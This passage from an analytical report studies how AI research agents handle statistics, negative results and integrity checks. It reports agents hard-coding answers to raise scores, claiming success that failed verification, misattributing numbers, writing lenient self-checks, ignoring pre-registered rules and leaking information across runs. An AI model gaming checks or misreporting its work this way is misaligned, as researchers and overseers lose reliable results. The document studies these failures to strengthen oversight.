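4. Give subsamples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, and count how often they choose the original analysis.

Let $a_1$ be the share of reruns that choose the original analysis in the favourable group, and $a_0$ the share in the unfavourable group. If there is no real effect, a valid p-value is $u$ or lower with probability $u$. By Bayes' rule, the chance of such a favourable p-value, given that the agent chose this analysis, is

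$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}.$$

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, the correction doesn't change the p-value. In the restaurant study of the minimum wage, Luna's original p-value was 0.0252. Luna chose the analysis at rates of 12.6% and 7.2% in the two groups, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.0433. The upper confidence limit, which allows for the limited number of reruns, is 0.052, so the finding no longer passes at the 5% level. In the immigration study, the p-value rose from 0.0123 to 0.0299, and the finding still passes.

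The replay method's correction can be much smaller than one based on the number of tests. In the restaurant study, it raised Sol's p-value from 0.027 to 0.053, while Sol's own correction raised it to 0.70. The replay method adjusts for how much the result influenced the agent's choice of analysis, not for every analysis the agent tried.

In the simulated employment trial, the correction cut Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. On data from three published studies, it cut the rate from 97% to 5.9%. These are the best results for any of the corrections on the kind of open-ended analysis that agents now do.

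The correction also misses many real effects. Gunsilius and colleagues added a true effect on employment to new simulated trials and compared the replay method with a single test of employment fixed in advance.

| True effect on employment | Test fixed in advance | Replay correction |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 percentage points | 79% | 49% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99% | 88% |

The comparison favours the fixed test, which assumes the researcher already knew where to look. It still shows why a researcher with a definite question should register the analysis instead of relying on a later correction.

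The method also takes a lot of computation, since the 5.1% figure required 640 reruns for each finding. In 19 of the 99 datasets, the agent never chose its original analysis again, so there was nothing to estimate and the finding counted as not significant. In early experiments, the agents noticed that the sample size in the codebook didn't match the smaller subsample and spent time trying to reconcile the two, so the economists had to change those numbers for every rerun.

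Several assumptions limit where the method applies. The agent must select in much the same way on a subsample, typically a tenth of the data, as it does on the full dataset. It must also describe its analysis accurately, so that the reruns can be matched. The data must consist of independent units, such as people or restaurants, which rules out time series such as Gençay's market returns and Shin's growth forecasts. The researcher must also choose the prompt without looking at the data, because the method can rerun the agent but can't reproduce the researcher's choices.

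### What each correction would cost

If each run in the training example takes five minutes, as in Karpathy's loop, the corrections differ enormously in cost.

| Method | Extra training runs | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-maximum bar | None | None |
| 19 null searches of 100 runs each | 1,900 | 6.6 days |
| Three batches of five seeds, combined as e-values | 30 | 2.5 hours |
| Replay of the whole search, 640 times | 64,000 | 222 days |
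| One registered test with 10 seeds per recipe | 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes |

Here the registered test is clearly the best way to establish the claim, if there is an unused holdout. The expected-maximum bar is still useful during the search as an easy way to decide whether any schedule should get a final test. E-values make sense if each run is expensive enough that stopping early would save a significant amount of money.

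The balance is different for a finished survey or trial, because collecting a second dataset might take years, while an agent can repeat its analysis in minutes. Hundreds of reruns may therefore be feasible. For trading strategies, the researcher can use the bar or null searches now but must wait for new market data to confirm the result.

The bar and the null searches both depend on an accurate count of attempts. If an agent makes 1,000 attempts in the training example but records only 100, the researcher will set the bar at 1.0 point instead of 1.3, and the null searches will be ten times too short.

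## Recording negative results

Setting an expected-maximum bar or running a null search requires the true number of attempts, most of which are failures. A loop that undoes every unsuccessful change can leave only successes in the project history, so the failures need a separate record in the trial ledger. Outsiders can also compare the ledger with the final report to see which results the researcher left out, and later agents can check whether somebody has already tried their idea.

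An agent's own summary is a poor record of negative results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a test called EviBound in which an agent working from a prompt alone claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none of the claims passed verification. The gap between claimed and verified success closed only when the system's design required verification.

Trehan and Chopra, of the AI lab Lossfunk, describe the same behaviour in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (January 2026). They tried four times to have agents produce a machine learning paper from start to finish. Three attempts failed, and the agents sometimes declared success despite obvious failures. The fourth led to a paper reporting a negative result, and Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference for work done mainly by AI, accepted it. The conference received 315 submissions, which AI reviewers cut to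 80, and human reviewers then helped the organisers choose 48, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*. The acceptance shows that an agent's failed idea can be worth reading about, but one paper at an experimental venue doesn't show that negative results are easy to publish.

### What an entry contains

The researcher or agent should write each ledger entry in two parts. Before the run, they state the claim and the frozen rule. Afterwards, they add whether the run was valid, the result, the verdict and the reason for it. If they abandon a run halfway, the first part stays in the ledger without a result, and a reader can ask what happened.

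Software can enforce some of this. *OmniScientist* (2026), a preprint on an automated research system, describes checks that stop an agent from finishing a stage of its work until it has filled in certain fields, including a falsification criterion and a verdict of supported, refuted, mixed, null or infeasible. If the agent reports two or more p-values, it must give the number of tests it ran. That number has to include any analyses moved out of the main findings, so the agent can't weaken the multiplicity correction by demoting a disappointing result. However, the check on the falsification criterion requires only that the field isn't empty, so an agent could pass it with a criterion that no result would meet.

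Suppose the agent in the training example tried 100 changes and the new learning-rate schedule looked best, with an apparent gain of one point. The final test might then produce this entry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Trial 101; plan committed 4 May, first run started 5 May |
| Origin | Best of 100 changes on the validation set, one run each; apparent gain 1.0 point |
| Claim | The new schedule raises average accuracy across seeds for this model, dataset and training budget |
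| Frozen rule | 10 fresh seeds per recipe, scored once on the holdout. Support above 0.29 points, refutation below 0.21, otherwise inconclusive |
| Validity | Valid: all 20 runs finished, budgets were equal, the evaluator's hash matched and nobody repeated a run |
| Result | Old recipe 80.02%, new recipe 80.14%; gain 0.12 points, 90% interval from −0.17 to 0.41 |
| Verdict | Refuted: any improvement is smaller than half a point |
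| Reason | The upper bound of 0.41 is below 0.5. The validation gain was probably luck, but this test did not examine the cause |
| Action | Keep the old recipe; test again only if the model or dataset changes |

The reason field separates what the test established from what the researcher suspects. Otherwise, a later agent might read "the validation gain was luck" as a finding and build on it.

### A published list of failed criteria

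*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* is one of the few papers that publish their failures as a list, which it calls a "kill ledger". Each of the ledger's 11 entries gives the place where a claim or rule failed and the suspected mechanism. Four are kill criteria, results that the author had registered as grounds for giving up a claim.

One of the four concerns a signal that had seemed to give 34,200 training steps of warning before a model acquired an ability. In a registered confirmation, the signal raised false alarms on new runs in which the model never acquired the ability. It had largely been detecting the changes the author made to shift when the ability appeared, not the approach of the ability. If the author had stopped at the earlier validation, the paper would have contained an impressive but wrong result.

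Another entry records the failure of a rule that had already passed its tests. The rule predicted that the ability would appear about 975 steps after the warning signal, give or take 150. In two blind tests on new configurations, it was right for 19 of 20 runs. But when the author halved the learning rate, the gap grew to 2.27 times its former length. The author replaced the fixed number of steps with a ratio, registered the new rule and tested it on five new runs. It predicted all five correctly, but five is a small sample, and a rule that was right only 55% of the time would still have a 5% chance of doing the same. The failure was still informative because it showed when the original rule could be trusted.

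The list does not include every trial. Two earlier versions of an artificial language meant to trigger false alarms both failed, but they appear only in the main text. The categories are also applied loosely, as the limitations section calls one failure a kill clause while the ledger lists it as an ordinary failed prediction. A reader can learn a good deal about why particular claims failed but can't count the attempts.

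### An entry before every run

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, describe a much more complete log. Their agent spent about ten weeks redesigning an image classifier whose attention mechanism compares feature channels instead of image regions. Before each training run, the agent had to record its hypothesis, the exact change and the expected cost. From the second phase, it also had to cite earlier work or declare that it was extrapolating. After the run, it added the accuracy, the difference from the best version so far and a short interpretation. It kept the change if accuracy improved and undid it otherwise.

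The published table lists 111 experiments, and the agent discarded 76 of them. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 26.9 points over the first 63 experiments. The first change, which added a standard component to each block, accounted for 21.4 of those points. In one stretch of 29 experiments, the agent kept only six changes, with an average gain of 0.17 points. Someone who saw only the final design couldn't tell that nearly all the progress came at the start.

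The table also lets readers check the agent's verdicts, and many look weak. The template included a hypothesis but no threshold, so the only rule was to beat the best score so far. Nine of the 35 accepted changes gained 0.05 points or less. The standard CIFAR test sets have 10,000 images, so each of those changes added at most five correct classifications. The agent kept one change that gained 0.01 points and discarded another that gained the same amount. Safdar and Saadeldin did not repeat every accepted change with several seeds, and some of the small gains and losses are probably noise.

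In the second phase, which used the CIFAR-100 dataset, the agent discarded a change that scored 84.11%, even though the best version it accepted in that phase scored 83.37% under the usual training schedule. The discarded run may have trained for longer than the others, which would make the comparison unfair, but the table has no field for validity or for the reason for a verdict. Six experiment numbers are also missing from the sequence without explanation. The agent may have dropped those ideas before running them, or the runs may have failed.

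Even with the log, the agent sometimes repeated itself. It tried the same arrangement of layers in experiments 19 and 36, and lost accuracy both times. The second attempt may have been reasonable, because the training recipe had changed in between. Some findings reversed when conditions changed. On CIFAR-10, turning off two techniques that blend training images raised accuracy by 0.68 points. On CIFAR-100, with a larger model, turning a mild version of one of them back on raised it by 0.77 points. Safdar and Saadeldin therefore recommend recording the dataset, model size and training length beside each accepted finding, and retesting the most important ones whenever these change. The same should apply to discarded ideas, or the agent will rule out changes that would now work.

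### When a recorded negative is wrong

A negative entry can also be wrong under the conditions it describes. Suppose the new schedule shows a gain of 0.05 points. With 10 seeds per recipe, the 90% interval runs from −0.24 to 0.34, which refutes a half-point improvement. With three seeds, it runs from −0.49 to 0.59, so the test was underpowered and the schedule could still be worth adopting. If a configuration error stopped the new recipe halfway through training, the run was broken and the 0.05 is not evidence about the schedule. An entry that reads "gain 0.05, discarded" would look the same in all three cases.

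Confusing these cases can end good research early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, \$3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

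The agents' opening ideas were good, and the reviewers recognised some of their own early approaches in them. But both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after testing them on small, hand-picked or synthetic data. One agent was looking for a way to detect when a tabular model's input data had changed in character. It considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the work, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent's own AI reviewer had similarly noted that failing with six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that nothing would work.

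The other agent dropped its main claim after one early null result, then used far more computing power showing that its negative finding held across model sizes. That effort would have been better spent on the original claim. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

An agent can discard a good idea even with a sound test if it runs the test only once. In the training example, a schedule that truly adds half a point scores below the old recipe in about 19% of comparisons between single runs. An agent that tries six such schedules once each, and drops any that scores lower, has about a 71% chance of dropping at least one.

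When the AI reviews came back negative, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing stronger tests. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. That agent registered its hypotheses and honestly reported a negative finding, but its experiments were still underpowered, which shows that an honestly recorded negative result can be unreliable.

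The study covers only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and newer models may do better. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not abstain, which Kirgis and colleagues think may have pushed one of them towards a negative result. A ledger can avoid forcing a conclusion. It should allow the verdict "refuted" only if the test had a good chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. Otherwise the entry should read "inconclusive" and state how many runs would settle the question, so that an agent can decide where to spend any money left over.

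### What 936 agents did with their failures

The largest test so far of how agents treat negative results ran for 12 weeks in the autumn of 2026. Thirty-five human laboratories set 936 agents to work on a shared preprint server, and the agents produced 936 studies with code and data. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises the resulting preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, which has not been peer reviewed.

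Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected their own claims before their studies came out, making 32 corrections in total. Times Higher Education quotes one that began "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE". The preprint also found that agents commonly acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones. Once negative results earned the same credit, other agents cited them just as often, and only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Even registered reports in psychology found support about twice as often. The low figure eases concern about selective reporting, but it doesn't show that the negative results were correct.

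Many null results were overstated. Of 552 abstracts that reported them, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed. In one case, agents sent too many requests to a server, then plotted the thousands of error messages they received as a "collapse" in a system's ability to improve itself. The numbers themselves were well documented, but a figure that matches its source can still fail to support the conclusion drawn from it. The agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported figures to their source files, and audits by other agents reproduced every claim they tested.

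Reviewers who saw only the text did little to correct this. One laboratory founded a journal in which agents served as authors, editors and referees. The text-only referees objected to the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions openly described the limitation. Their objections therefore hardly distinguished faulty papers from corrected ones. The referees also penalised authors for the disclosure that a record of failures needs.

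Running the code worked much better. An editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data. Seventy-seven of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. In another case, an agent checked its own submission after an editor's warning, found that the test answers had leaked, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant.

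The evidence for the agents' good habits warrants caution. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, notes that the laboratories themselves reported how much their staff had intervened, and that nobody has fully verified those reports. The figure for self-corrections comes from one laboratory, so it may reflect that laboratory's instructions more than a general tendency.

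### Who has to read the log

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent could read its own log, but the log didn't constrain it much. Near the end, the agent repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of operation, then proposed another small variation on the current one. Five of these variations failed in a row. The agent had identified the problem correctly, but nothing in the loop required it to act on that conclusion.

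A separate reader with access to the code can do more. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a preprint on autonomous research agents, an agent tested whether adding an embedding, a numerical representation of some data, improved a model's results. In its planned controls, scrambled embeddings and different random seeds changed the results as much as the real embeddings did. The agent had written a rule for this situation before seeing any results, but it ignored the rule and reported an improvement in its abstract. An AI reviewer reran the work, reproduced every number and still objected to the abstract. The agent then revised its main claim to say that it had not established an improvement.

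Human readers often miss this kind of mismatch. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites a trial in which 203 reviewers received a manuscript with ten major errors planted in it. The reviewers found about a third of the errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Comparing a verdict with a registered rule is a narrower task than reviewing a manuscript, and probably an easier one, but someone still has to be assigned to do it.

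AI reviewers can share this weakness. The same survey describes agents that reviewed 72 student research projects and reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), by contrast, reports on a series of pre-registered studies that an AI agent ran and wrote up. Once the inputs were right, AI reviewers found no arithmetic errors, and most of their refusals to pass a report concerned claims in the prose. No report passed before the third round, and one took 21 rounds. Some later objections were to mistakes that the repairs had introduced, and no human judged whether the reviewers were right. For now it makes sense to have software or an agent match every figure to its run, and to have a person compare each claim with its registered rule.

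The reader also needs the power to reject a report. The COMPare team could only ask medical journals for corrections, and the journals published fewer than half of its letters. In the training example, the right reader is the engineer who decides whether to adopt the new schedule. That engineer should read the ledger before the agent's report, check that all 101 trials are there, and keep the old recipe if the verdict doesn't support everything the report claims.

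## Where structural constraints fall short

Reading every ledger entry takes time, and a busy engineer will skip some. Software that made leaderboard-chasing impossible would save that time, and there is a good case for trying to build it. An agent can't tune a recipe to data it never touches, lower a threshold in a file it can't edit, or delete a failed trial from a ledger that only accepts additions. These protections don't depend on the agent's honesty or the wording of the prompt, so they restrain both careless and determined agents. This is useful because agents have also attacked scoring systems.

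A constraint prevents only the failures its designer anticipated. In the experiments below, some failures happened because the designer left useful information where the agent could access it, and better software would have prevented them. Others happened because the score measured the wrong thing, which takes judgement to notice. A few of the hardest problems come from rewarding people or agents for a particular answer.

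### One loop, two behaviours

The speech task in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, a July 2026 preprint, was to identify which Quran verses someone had recited, using an error-prone automatic transcript, and to divide the transcript by verse. The score was the sum of three error rates, for identifying the verses, assigning words to them, and rejecting recordings that weren't recitation. Lower was better, and a program that did nothing scored 2.0.

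Claude Code and Codex each had three runs with the same instructions, blank file and limit of 30 experiments or one hour. All six arrived at much the same method. Claude Code then stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, with an average score of 0.078. Codex ran 16 to 30 experiments and reached 0.007, largely by writing the answers for particular recordings into its program. Its three final programs contained between 19 and 41 verse identifiers, while Claude Code's contained none. One Codex program had an entry that matched a single garbled transcript to its verse.

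All three runs that memorised were Codex's. If the two agents had been equally inclined to memorise, the chance of this would be 1 in 20, which suggests that an agent's disposition matters. But the loop also made memorisation easy. It scored the agents on the same 258 recordings they were optimising against, its failure report printed the correct verses, and the instructions didn't prohibit using them.

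The team then registered three predictions and ran a second study with a different loop. They held out 107 recordings, told the agents about the holdout, removed the correct verses from the failure report and gave each run a fresh, isolated workspace. Codex stopped memorising answers, and no memorised answers appeared in any of the twelve runs across the four groups. Six of those runs were exploratory and used two other tools, Cursor and Antigravity.

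Disposition therefore seems to have mattered only while the answers were available. The preprint's conclusion credits "one paragraph of disclosure" for the change, but it acknowledges elsewhere that the loop changed in four ways at once. Withholding the answers may have been enough on its own. The preprint also reports only three runs per agent on one task, and does not claim that either behaviour is a lasting trait. Both underlying models are now old.

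Restraint was also a poor guide to quality. On the held-out recordings, Codex's combined error for identifying and dividing verses averaged 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code. The team had expected Codex's method to transfer badly, but its extra tuning on the training recordings neither helped nor hurt its performance on new ones.

The team also found unforeseen ways for information to pass between runs. One Codex run used the project's shared history to read another agent's unfinished solution. Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs" in its persistent memory. The team was right to discard the contaminated runs and rebuild the workspaces, but it could do so only because someone noticed the contamination.

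### Rules that nobody enforced

A rule in the instructions is much weaker than a restriction in the software. In the preprint *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 unsolved research problems from ten scientists and asked each agent to research every problem and write a paper on it. The instructions stated all the criteria in advance, including that every reported number must match an entry in the logs.

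Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. A single violation was enough to fail a paper, but those six agents still never passed when Lee and colleagues required papers to meet only 90% of the criteria.

The most common defect was missing or inadequate required files, which affected 128 submissions. Depending on the problem, the required files included a dated plan written before the evaluation runs, training logs for each seed, and a record of what the agent had tried. The agents could skip producing these files, whereas Otterson's harness would not start without a committed plan.

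The table lists some of the defects, each with a plausible remedy. The counts come from the preprint, but the remedies are suggestions that it didn't test.

| Defect | Papers, out of 135 | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate records | 128 | Software that requires a plan and saves the logs itself |
| Mismatch between paper and code | 90 | Copy settings into the paper automatically; have a reader check the description |
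| Numbers that contradict the evidence | 85 | Fill tables directly from the result files |
| Claims of work the agent never did | 68 | Compare each claim with the record of runs |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 | Keep that data outside the workspace |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | Review by someone who knows the field |

Software can handle most of keeping the records, producing the tables and protecting the holdout, but it can do much less about misleading comparisons, because every number in one may be correct.

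A check is also unreliable if the agent writes it. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes, but its launch program included only one size. The agent then built a completeness check from that program's list, and the check reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. A check against the original plan would have caught this. Lee and colleagues examined 64 of the agents' working records by hand and found similarly lenient self-checking in 58.

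Lee and colleagues also criticise agents for giving up too easily, which they found in 34 of the 64 records. In one, Sol's method missed its targets, and Sol made substantial attempts to improve it before writing a paper that reported the shortfall. Lee and colleagues object to the decision to stop, not to the negative finding. However, an agent that keeps revising its method until it meets the target is running a search, so its success would need a test on fresh data.

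The figure of 114 failures depends partly on the judge, GPT-6 Astra. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), an independent reanalysis, had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the same criteria. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while Astra had passed six. Both judges found OpenAI's agents the most reliable, so bias towards its own maker does not fully explain Astra's ranking. The exact failure rate is less certain than the conclusion that most of the papers had serious faults.

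### Real numbers in the wrong place

Someone who reads only the finished paper can't tell whether a plausible number came from the experiment it is attributed to. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore traced numbers from 18 of the submissions back to the agents' files. Of the 211 numbers that reported results, 53 lacked proper support. Six of those were missing from the files, and the other 47 belonged to something else, such as a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way.

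In some cases, the paper reported a standard deviation as an average, or the baseline's score as the new method's. In others, it reported one seed's result as the average of several. In the training example, that last mistake could make a lucky run look like evidence that the new schedule works.

An automatic search of the agent's files for each reported number accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, because those files can contain thousands of values. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting.

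Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter check. When a number appears in a result file, their program compares the words around it in the paper with the label on the stored value. For a reported entropy of 0.8749, it found a stored value of 0.87487 labelled as the same kind of entropy. It then repeated the comparison with up to ten nearby false values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751, and certified the number only because none of them matched as well.

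Human labellers judged that 78 of the 85 numbers the program certified were supported. But the program certified only about a quarter of all the results, and 57% of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72% in another were also traceable. A gate that rejected every uncertified number would therefore reject more good numbers than bad ones. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, recognised 95% of the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. It makes sense to let the program approve what it can and send the rest to a person, perhaps with a language model's opinion attached.

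The official judge checked only two or three aspects of number traceability per paper, so it may have missed a lot. It rated Opus 5.5 almost as highly as Sol for integrity, but the stricter program certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 reports its headline figures correctly but is less careful with the others. If they are right, a gate that covers only headline figures would give false confidence in the rest of the paper.

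### When a gate measures paperwork

Some systems control the claims as well as the numbers. The technical report *ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, May 2026) describes a system that allows a claim into a paper only after it passes an evidence gate. The gate is a list of the files required for that type of claim, and software checks that they exist, contain certain text or match a recorded hash. A claim about effectiveness, for example, might need a record of controlled runs, a frozen baseline and an audit.

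In an early study of 225 runs, the gate had no detectable effect on the quality of the agents' claims. Xia and Wang recorded this as a properly powered negative result. They later found that the scoring script had wrongly counted introductory sentences as unsupported claims. This error had mainly penalised reports written without the gate, so fixing it should have made the gate look less useful.

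A later study of 16 tasks, with three runs of each, was more favourable. The full system reduced the share of unsupported claims from about 13% with an ordinary prompt to about 5%. This met the registered threshold of a 40% relative reduction, but a comparison across the tasks gave a p-value of 0.08. Removing only the evidence gate raised the share by 5.4 percentage points. Xia and Wang don't explain why the earlier study found nothing, so the gate's effect remains uncertain.

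The measure also favours the system, because the system tells agents to cite evidence and the measure counts citations. The scoring script marks a claim as supported if it refers to a file, table, metric or computation that exists in the workspace, without checking whether that evidence agrees with the claim. For example, a report that the new schedule adds one point would count as supported if it cited the results file, even if the file showed a gain of 0.12. The agents also made fewer claims under the full system, which may be an improvement or may mean that they left out useful findings.

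A pilot on scientific programming avoided part of this problem because an outside benchmark's tests checked the code. An agent solved 24 of 50 steps with the system and seven without it, and its share of unsupported claims fell from 9.1% to 2.6%. The increase in solved steps can't be a side effect of counting citations. But the pilot ran each condition only once, drew its 50 steps from 15 problems, and compared the whole system with ordinary prompting, so it can't show that the gate caused the improvement.

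Xia and Wang warn that gates "can become paperwork if they reward documentation volume over critical reasoning". They also acknowledge that they haven't shown their system to be better than a simple checklist.

### Faults that improve the score

A loop that accepts only higher scores has no check against faults that raise them. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu, 2026) describes two examples from a search loop in which Claude Code repeatedly edited the instructions that three language models used to label quotations. The labels record whether cognitive scientists treat Bayesian models, which describe how people update beliefs, as accounts of what the brain does or merely as useful mathematics. The loop's score combined two measures of agreement between sets of labels.

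The models placed each quotation in one of seven bands and gave it a precise score within that band. One version of the instructions reached an agreement of 0.81 on held-out quotations, which looked excellent. A domain expert then noticed that the models had chosen the middle score of the band 99% of the time. This raised the measured agreement by removing differences between scores within the same band, but the precise scores no longer carried any information beyond the band itself.

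The expert also found that the instructions contained hints about the expected answers, because they named the most common band as the default and gave the approximate share of quotations in each band. Removing these hints lowered the score by about 0.04. The final instructions scored 0.76 on the held-out quotations.

Both faults also raised the score on held-out quotations, so the holdout couldn't reveal them. A holdout can't show that a shortcut works on every example, or that the score rewards the wrong thing. With a registered success threshold of 0.80, the version with the useless middle scores would have passed and the more honest one would have failed.

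Once the expert had identified the middle-score problem, software could guard against it. The loop now rejects any edit that lowers the share of scores away from the middle by more than two percentage points. However, it measures the drop from the current best version, so ten accepted edits could together lower the share by 20 points. A fixed minimum would prevent this gradual decline, which could not occur in the final search because the loop accepted only one edit.

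Kucuk and colleagues say they developed these checks in response to failures and did not register them in advance. Adding checks this way is less worrying than relaxing a threshold after seeing the results, because the checks made success harder. But only one expert labelled the quotations, so nobody knows how well a second expert would agree. The team also went through twelve rounds of revision, and earlier results on the 50 held-out quotations may have influenced its later choices.

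The Quran study had a less obvious measurement problem. Its held-out set contained 105 recitations and only two recordings that weren't recitations. Failing to reject one of those two added 0.5 to the score, as much as identifying the wrong verses in about 52 recitations. A single such mistake explains why Codex's average total score was worse than Claude Code's, even though Codex was better at identifying verses.

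The same imbalance affects the study's most impressive claim. The best program scored 0.079 and the company's existing software scored 0.760, which the preprint describes as a tenfold improvement. But the existing software had failed to reject one of the two recordings that were not recitation. Without the rejection component of the score, its error was about 0.26 and the improvement was roughly threefold, though the new program may still be much better. How much a missed rejection should count depends on how often users submit something other than recitation and how much harm the mistake does, so someone who knows the product has to decide that before registering a threshold.

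### Rewards for a surprising result

Registration also leaves the rewards for a publishable result in place. The philosopher of science Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, argues that even a perfect plan, followed exactly, would not solve the crisis. Journals favour new findings, which may at first mean evidence that a treatment works and, once that is familiar, evidence that it doesn't. Results in many fields depend on small choices of design and analysis, so a researcher can register a design likely to contradict the published literature and follow it faithfully. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking".

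Even honest plans can produce a misleading literature if journals favor positive results. If 20 laboratories each register one test of a useless learning-rate schedule at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will show an improvement, and journals may publish only the tests that do.

One reply is that registration makes the other 19 studies easier to find. A public registry works somewhat like a trial ledger for a whole field, but only if researchers eventually report their results, and many don't report them fully. Maziarz cites a 2023 study by van den Akker and colleagues, in which about half of preregistered psychology studies left out at least one planned hypothesis. Another reply is that conflicting results from careful studies can be informative, because they may show that an effect depends on the study design. That helps only if someone tests the difference, which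 again may be less rewarding than publishing another surprising result.

Registered reports address part of the objection, and Maziarz agrees that they seem more effective against the suppression of null results. Authors could still choose questions and designs for their novelty, but they couldn't gain acceptance by finding a surprising answer.

Simply rewarding null results would instead encourage selective reporting in favour of "no effect". Maziarz cites a 2024 analysis by Dreber and colleagues that found signs of this in preregistered economics experiments. The reward should depend on the quality of the test, whatever its result.

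### When a ban makes fabrication more attractive

Registration can also change which kind of misconduct is worthwhile. In a simple game-theoretic model, a researcher gains $R$ from a positive result, loses $c$ for each honest experiment, and loses $F$ by fabricating a result, where $F$ includes the risk of punishment. If $R$ is 50, $c$ is 1 and $F$ is 30, fabrication has a net benefit of 20.

A researcher with a useless idea has a 5% chance of a positive result in each honest experiment. Without registration, the researcher can repeat the experiment until one succeeds. This takes 20 attempts on average and yields a net benefit of 30, more than fabrication would bring. If registration limits the researcher to one attempt, the expected benefit of an honest test falls to 1.5, and fabrication becomes the better option for someone who cares only about the reward.

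With one permitted attempt and a probability $s$ of success, honesty pays better when

$$sR - c > R - F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s > 1 - \frac{F-c}{R}.$$

In this example, the researcher needs more than a 42% chance of success. If readers trust registered studies more and the value of a positive result rises to 70, the researcher needs more than 59%. Greater trust in registration can therefore make fabrication more tempting, especially for researchers with weak ideas.

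These figures are invented, and the model leaves out honesty as a motive. Many researchers would never fabricate data, and for them a limit of one attempt cuts the chance of a false positive from near certainty to 5%. The overall effect depends on how many people would switch from repeating experiments to fabricating results, which we can't learn from the model.

It suggests two remedies. An outside evaluator can run the test and record the score, which makes fabrication much harder and so raises $F$. Or a journal or employer can pay the same reward for any well-run test. An honest researcher then receives $R-c$ and a fabricator receives $R-F$, so the honest researcher does better whenever running the experiment costs less than faking it.

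Managers of AI agents can make the same mistake through a prompt or a training reward. In the immigration study, asking for a supporting result was enough to change Claude Code's verdicts. An agent may have no career incentives, but the research loop will still select for successes if the person who reads its reports keeps only those.

### Judging claims by attempts to refute them

Another proposal is to judge an agent's claim by how well it survives attempts to refute it. The agent making the claim would register a falsification threshold, and a second agent would try to produce a result that meets it. If the claim is that a schedule works, the second agent would look for seeds, datasets or training lengths for which it doesn't.

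The number of failed attempts to find a fault means little by itself. If five independent attempts each have a 30% chance of finding a real fault, all five will miss it only 17% of the time. But if all five use the same faulty scoring script, they may miss it every time. Claude Fable 5's completeness check could never have found the four missing runs, however often the agent repeated it, so it was not a severe test in Mayo's sense.

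Critics who earn credit for every objection can easily produce weak ones, as the text-only referees did when they criticised corrected papers almost as often as faulty ones. It is better to require a runnable test of each objection and to reward careful tests even when the claim survives. Critics also need a limit on how many objections they can try, because one who tries 100 useless objections can find an apparent failure by luck.

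For the new learning-rate schedule, the engineer could give a second agent the frozen recipe, the full ledger and a fixed budget, and ask it to find a practical condition in which the gain disappears. Any failure it found would need confirmation with fresh seeds. The engineer would still have to decide which conditions matter. The schedule probably isn't worth adopting if it fails on the next model the team plans to train, but it may still be good if it fails only on a type of chip nobody uses.
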